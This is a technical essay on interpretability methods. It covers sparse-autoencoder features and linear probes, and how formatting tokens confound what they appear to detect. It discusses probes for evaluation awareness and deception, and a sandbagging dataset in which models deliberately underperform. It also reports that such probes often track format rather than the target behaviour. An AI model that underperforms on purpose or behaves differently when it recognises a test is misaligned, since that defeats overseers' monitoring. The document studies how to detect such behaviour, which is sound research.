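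In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average the model's vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before the SAE encodes them. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average. Their Cross-Chunk SAE instead predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk that the model processed separately, which favours content both chunks share over the exact wording of either.

In a base model of the Qwen family, 34.8% of randomly chosen Mean-Chunk features passed a test for high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. A feature passed if at least six of ten strong examples shared a concept that no simple surface rule, such as a punctuation pattern, could explain. Given one chunk from a pair with few words in common, Cross-Chunk ranked the other chunk among its top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for a temporal SAE, the best token-level method.

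The clearest evidence about token dependence comes from passages in which a writer abandons one plan for another. These passages often contain "wait", but so do sentences with no change of plan, such as "Please wait by the entrance". Wang and colleagues removed the typical cue words from the passages. A Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. With the cue words left in, the temporal SAE detected reasoning best.

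For chat data, the closest match is the method in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), which averages over a whole user or assistant turn. In a language model's ratings, the resulting features described a turn's general character more completely than single-token features did.

Averaging does not by itself remove formatting tokens. Averaging the vectors and then projecting them on a direction gives the same score as projecting each vector and averaging the results:

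$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\Big)\cdot w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\cdot w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t n_t\,m_t$$

The last expression adds up the total activation of each token type in the chunk and divides by the chunk's length, so common tokens again have a large influence. Massive activations can distort these averages, as they can a difference of means, so anyone who averages over chunks or turns should check the result with and without the first position and the template tokens.

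## Experiments that test whether the feature or the format is responding

A feature may be more active at newlines in conversations that contain an apology, but those conversations can also differ from the others in length, layout and wording. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to change one and keep the rest fixed.

### Why observed contrasts are not enough

Let $C$ be 1 for texts with the content of interest and 0 for the others, and let $F$ do the same for a format. If the two effects simply add up, the activation is

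$$a = \mu + \gamma C + \varphi F + \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of the content and $\varphi$ the effect of the format. If every text with the content also has the format, and no other text has either, $C$ and $F$ are always equal and the difference between the groups is $\gamma + \varphi$. A difference of 4 could come entirely from the content, entirely from the format, or from both. More texts of the same kind would measure the sum more precisely but could not divide it. Testing on held-out texts doesn't help either if content and format go together there too.

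Noël examined a set of 400 prompts that several studies use to score probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so the two groups also differ in format. Directions built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

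SAEs may make such mix-ups more likely. Ma and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which reasoning texts share one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise vary along many directions. With perpendicular directions and a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of activations, the best sparse description shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4, the cue has size 1, and the remaining variation also has a total size of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions. The cue shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The other components are typically around 0.1, so most become zero, and together they keep only about 1% of their squared size. The analysis describes an idealised decoding step and not how real SAEs train, so the paper presents it as motivation for its experiments.

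### Insert the token into other text

Adding "wait" to a recipe should raise a feature's activation if the feature responds to the word, but should hardly affect it if the feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues applied this test to features that appeared to represent reasoning in six language models.

They first compared texts that contained written-out reasoning with ordinary web texts, 1,000 of each, all cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning came either from difficult mathematics problems or from general questions. For each model, layer and dataset, they selected up to 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation.

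Next they ranked the tokens for each feature by mean activation in the reasoning texts. The main text gives minimum counts only for token pairs and triples, but an appendix sets a minimum of five occurrences for single tokens. With as few as five occurrences, some tokens could still rank high by chance. Inserting those tokens would probably have little effect, so ranking errors would make features look less dependent on tokens than they are.

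The researchers then inserted highly ranked tokens into web texts and compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the text, or inserting pairs and triples. They classified each feature using the method that had the largest effect.

| Model | Strong response ($d \ge 0.8$) | Any response ($d \ge 0.2$) |
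|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, three layers | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 3 4B, three layers | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

Across all 22 configurations, 43–96% of the features responded. The abstract gives the range as 45–90%, but that covers only the 14 main configurations, shown in the first three rows of the table. The 95% and 96% results come from two configurations that selected features by a different statistic.

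"Any response" includes weak ones. If activations are normally distributed, $d = 0.2$ means that an altered text has a higher activation than an unaltered one only about 56% of the time. In the Gemma 2 models, most of the features that responded did so weakly. These results suggest that inserted tokens affect many supposed reasoning features, but they don't establish that tokens explain most of those features' activation.

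Sampling error is a minor concern here, even though choosing the best of eight methods can produce false positives. With 500 texts per group, a $d$ of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. The chance that a feature with no response reaches 0.2 with at least one of the eight methods is less than 1%.

A bigger concern is that the paper describes no control with random tokens. Inserting any three words makes a text unusual, and a feature might respond to that rather than to the words themselves. In one configuration, putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of features. The first positions in a text often have unusual activations anyway, so putting random tokens there would have been a useful comparison.

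For the same configuration (layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, on mathematics), the paper also reports activation sizes. The mean across features was 416.5 in unaltered web text, 549.8 after insertion and 558.3 in reasoning text. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2. Insertion therefore reproduced almost the entire difference in means between web text and reasoning text, but only about a third of the difference in medians, apparently because a few features with very large activations dominate the means.

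The token table alone would not have predicted these results. In all seven combinations of model and layer in the main experiments, a feature's top 30 tokens accounted for a smaller average share of its total activation on the mathematics dataset than on the general questions. Yet in five of the seven, more features responded to insertion on the mathematics dataset. Layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest average share, 0.40, but 90% of its features responded. A feature can react strongly to "wait" even if most of its total activation comes from hundreds of other tokens.

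### Search for counterexamples

Features that did not respond to inserted tokens could still depend on a style of writing. In the 14 main configurations, 364 features were left, and Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them, up to 20 per configuration. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked at each feature's strongest examples and guessed what pattern it detected. It then wrote two kinds of text to challenge the reasoning label:

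- Text without reasoning that followed the pattern. It counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level found in reasoning text.
- A paraphrase of reasoning text that kept the meaning. It counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that level.

The procedure stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of 126 others from the additional experiments.

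One feature responded to sentences that state a purpose and then list steps. Directions for tourists to a ruined temple activated it strongly. Another feature responded to "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, and instructions for packing china were enough to activate it.

How much this result means depends on how a genuine reasoning feature is defined. Ma and colleagues required it to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that uses the same phrases, and stable when the wording changes, a definition they call intentionally strict. A feature that correctly classified almost all ordinary text could still fail, because the procedure searched for exceptions and a few were enough to reject it. Such a feature might be useful for monitoring even if it is not a pure representation of reasoning.

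Some of the supposed counterexamples are also debatable. Directions to a temple involve planning, which some people would call reasoning. A paraphrase about a child who gives away 4 of her 7 stickers keeps the original's arithmetic but replaces its first-person working with a short description of the subtraction, so it contains less visible deliberation. No feature that truly tracked reasoning was available for comparison, so we don't know whether one could pass the test.

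Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual SAE features chosen by comparing activations. Their experiments do not rule out that a feature could respond to both reasoning and typical phrases, or that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features.

### Change the format and keep the content

Another test is to change a request's layout while keeping its content. A probe's classification should stay the same if the probe detects the content and change if it detects the layout.

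Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this approach on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. She collected four sets of prompts:

- test questions in benchmark format, from the standard benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
- casual prompts from an evaluation dataset, using the first turns of dialogues in MuTual
- real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots
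- the same kind of user requests, which another language model had rewritten in benchmark format

A standard probe learns from only the first and third sets, where format and purpose always go together. Devbunova also trained a probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both probes use layer 24 activations at the prompt's last token, and the table gives the share of prompts that each classified as evaluations.

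| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| test questions, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| evaluation dataset, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| user requests, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| user requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

For the standard probe, rewriting user requests in benchmark format raised the share from 0% to 94.5%. With the format held constant, the intended purpose changed the share by only 4.3 percentage points for benchmark prompts and not at all for casual ones. The probe had learned almost nothing but the format, and the results were nearly the same in every layer reported.

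Several checks support this explanation. Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts in the standard training sets, so the probe could not have used length as a shortcut. When the rewriting model gave the requests an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluations, so formal language was not the cause. Some early rewrites accidentally contained answers, and removing the answers raised the share of rewritten requests the probe misclassified from 55–70% to 94–95%.

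The second probe's result is weaker evidence that it detects evaluations. Its test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it could have succeeded by detecting which set each prompt came from. The casual evaluation prompts are opening lines of dialogues, which may contain no sign that someone is testing the model. They were also shorter than the other prompts.

The second probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluations. Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. But these prompts come from evaluations, so the result also suggests that the probe had not learned a general concept of evaluation. A stronger test would use more than one language model and datasets not used in training.

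Noël changed only the wording around the task text. Of the variance in the directions, 27.3% was common to all wordings, and most of the rest was specific to the evaluation wording or the deployment wording. With the evaluation wording fixed, the correlation between probe score and model size in four Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.82 to 0.94 depending on the deployment wording, so the choice of wording could reverse a conclusion about model size.

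The same applies to a direction for apology. If all the apologies in the training texts are formal letters with paragraph breaks, and all the other texts are single lines, the direction may partly represent letters. A researcher could separate apologies from letters by adding one-line apologies and letters without apologies. Minder and colleagues' template experiment tested something different, because it kept the text fixed and replaced the model's vectors at template tokens.

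### Change which tokens are averaged

Probes that score whole responses usually combine the scores of many tokens. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes cases where a deception probe's average score was wrong although its scores on individual tokens were reasonable.

The choice of which tokens to average over can reverse how a probe ranks deceptive and honest responses. Suppose a deceptive response has 95 tokens of explanation and markup with an average score of −0.5, followed by five answer tokens that each score 3. The average is −0.325 over the whole response but 3 over the last five tokens. If honest responses score 0 under both methods, the probe ranks the deceptive response below them when it averages all the tokens and above them when it averages only the last five.

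If a probe detects deception throughout a response, averaging its scores over two different sets of tokens should change how well it separates the groups but not which group scores higher. If the probe depends on layout, the higher-scoring group may change with the set of tokens, and rewriting the layout may affect the two averages differently.

In 2026, a researcher tested this on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by training probes on 287 role-playing examples and applying them to 912 responses from a dataset on *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The researcher scored each response in its original form and then after replacing it with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

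| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. After the researcher corrected an error in how the training conversations began, the difference was 0.395.

At an AUROC of 0.221, the probe separated the groups fairly well but in the wrong order. Replacing the response raised the AUROC to 0.428, where the order is still wrong and the separation is close to chance. The replacement therefore mostly removed whatever had reversed the ranking, rather than making the probe better at detecting deception. With the last four tokens, the AUROC went from slightly above chance to somewhat below it, so neither method gave a working deception detector.

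Besides the format, the fixed sentence changed the length of the response and the position of the answer. It also removed the reasoning that had determined whether a response counted as sandbagging, while the label stayed the same. In earlier tests, removing only the markup tags had not meaningfully improved the whole-response results, so the tags alone are an unlikely explanation. Each averaging method also had its own trained probe, so the comparison changed both the probe and the tokens it scored.

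The researcher listed further limits. The final test covered only one model, and in Gemma 2 9B the fixed sentence had almost no effect on the whole-response average. The responses came from an existing dataset, not from the model under study. A score based only on each question's source dataset reached an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have used the same information. The experiment shows that the choice of tokens can change the result considerably in this setup, but not that formatting caused the original reversal.

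Using only the last tokens doesn't necessarily remove the influence of format, because attention can carry information about the earlier layout to them. Devbunova's standard probe used just one token and still followed the format. Noël's directions also still differed across wordings when he used the prompt's last token instead of averaging all its tokens. Their average cosine similarity fell from 0.37 to 0.35, so the difference wasn't merely due to the number of formatting tokens in the average.

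### Remove the feature

Researchers can also delete a feature from the model's activations and measure how its predictions change. If the model uses the feature for apologies, removing it should make apologetic continuations less likely and leave unrelated predictions mostly unchanged. If the model does not use the feature, removing it should change very little.

For an SAE feature, the usual method is to subtract its contribution at every position where it is active:

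$$x' = x - f_k(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_k$$

Cho and colleagues deleted features that each correspond to one word and its variants. After each deletion, they measured the change in the model's logit for that word, which is the word's prediction score before the model converts scores to probabilities. For comparison, they deleted other features from the same SAE with similar activation sizes.

Deleting single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE drawn from five models and three SAE families. All 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B showed the effect, but only 9 of 26 did in Gemma 3 1B with GemmaScope, Google's set of SAEs. The effect was also significant among features with small activations, so large activations alone don't explain it.

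A second measurement, recovery, is the share of features whose word, after the deletion, stayed within twice its previous rank among the model's predictions at that layer. High recovery suggests that other features carry the same information.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
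| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family. However, they used LlamaScope only with the two Llama-based models and the other two families only with Gemma models, so the difference between LlamaScope and the others could come from the language model rather than the SAE family. Contrasts in which format and content vary together have the same problem.

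Comparisons within Gemma models provide better evidence. In Gemma 3 1B, changing the SAE family lowered recovery from 90.8% to 68.4%. Among 627 pairs of features for the same words in two Gemma models, deleting the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than deleting the GemmaScope feature, although recovery was about the same. In a controlled comparison in one layer, the activation rule alone did not explain the difference, so other aspects of training remain possible causes.

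The apparent importance of a feature also depends on whether the experiment measures logits or ranks. Deletion lowered the logit by a median of 0.37 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.002 in Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope. The Llama features look far more important by change in logit, although their words nearly always kept their rank.

These results don't apply directly to newlines, because the experiment excluded features for whitespace and special tokens. Function words such as "the" are perhaps the closest comparison, because they are also very common. In Gemma 2 2B, the two SAE families agreed on how many later layers a deletion affected in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but only 29% for function words. Cho and colleagues suggest that several features can share the representation of a frequent word. Deleting one newline feature might therefore have little effect even if the model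 relies on the information at the newline.

Deleting a feature can have a large effect without showing what the feature represents. For example, setting massive activations to zero ruins some models, even though those values hardly depend on the text. To support the label "apology", deleting a feature should lower the probability of apologetic words more than that of unrelated words, and more than deleting a random direction of the same size does.

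Strengthening a feature also gives ambiguous results. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their supposed reasoning features, accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Interfering with reasoning could cause such a drop, but so could disturbing the model in general.

### A design for the apology feature

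In the constructed apology example, the rows for the double newline, " sorry" and the date token "26" ranked high. Three changes to the conversations can test what the feature responds to. The researcher should measure each version at the newline directly after the apology and at any token that changes. The numbers below are invented.

The activation on "26" is a constant 0.6, so it cannot reflect anything the user wrote. To find the cause, the researcher can replace "26 Jul" with 30 other dates and put "26" into ordinary messages, for example as an invoice number. If every day in the date line has an activation near 0.6 but invoice numbers do not, the feature responds to that position in the template. If "26" stays near 0.6 everywhere and other numbers are near zero, the feature responds to the number. Changing the date should hardly affect the activation at the newline after the apology.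 A large change would mean that the template also affects the measurement there.

**Swapping the delimiter.** The researcher replaces the double newline after the apology with a single newline or a row of dashes, and makes the same change in matched conversations without an apology. The difference between the two groups is more informative than the activation itself. Suppose the double newline has an activation of 0.66 after an apology and 0.06 after other text. If the single newline has 0.50 and 0.05, most of the apology effect remains. If it has 0.05 in both groups, the effect depends on the double newline. That would not make the effect an artefact, because the model may gather information about the apology specifically at paragraph breaks. If the double newline had 0.66 in both groups, the feature would be responding to the layout.

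Paraphrases of the apology should include some that apologise without the word "sorry" and others that use "sorry" without apologising, as in "a sorry state". The table gives possible activations at the double newline for two features.

| Text before the newline | Feature for apologies | Feature for the word "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| apology with "sorry" | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| apology without "sorry" | 0.60 | 0.10 |
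| "sorry" without an apology | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| neither | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both features have the same activation in the first row, so conversations with ordinary apologies cannot distinguish them. For the apology feature, adding an apology raises the activation by 0.56 when "sorry" is present and by 0.54 when it is not. Adding "sorry" raises it by 0.06 when there is an apology and by 0.04 when there is not. These effects are reversed for the word feature.

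Comparing versions of the same conversation removes much of the variation between conversations. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting an average difference of 0.1 takes about 125 conversations, by the sample-size formula for a token's mean. The researcher should not have used these conversations to find the feature or choose its top tokens.

Each edit also needs a control edit of similar size, such as paraphrasing a sentence that has nothing to do with the apology. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should check that each paraphrase still apologises. The researcher should also check the tokens after each edit. Some tokenisers join a full stop to the newlines after it, so changing the punctuation can replace the double newline with a different token type.
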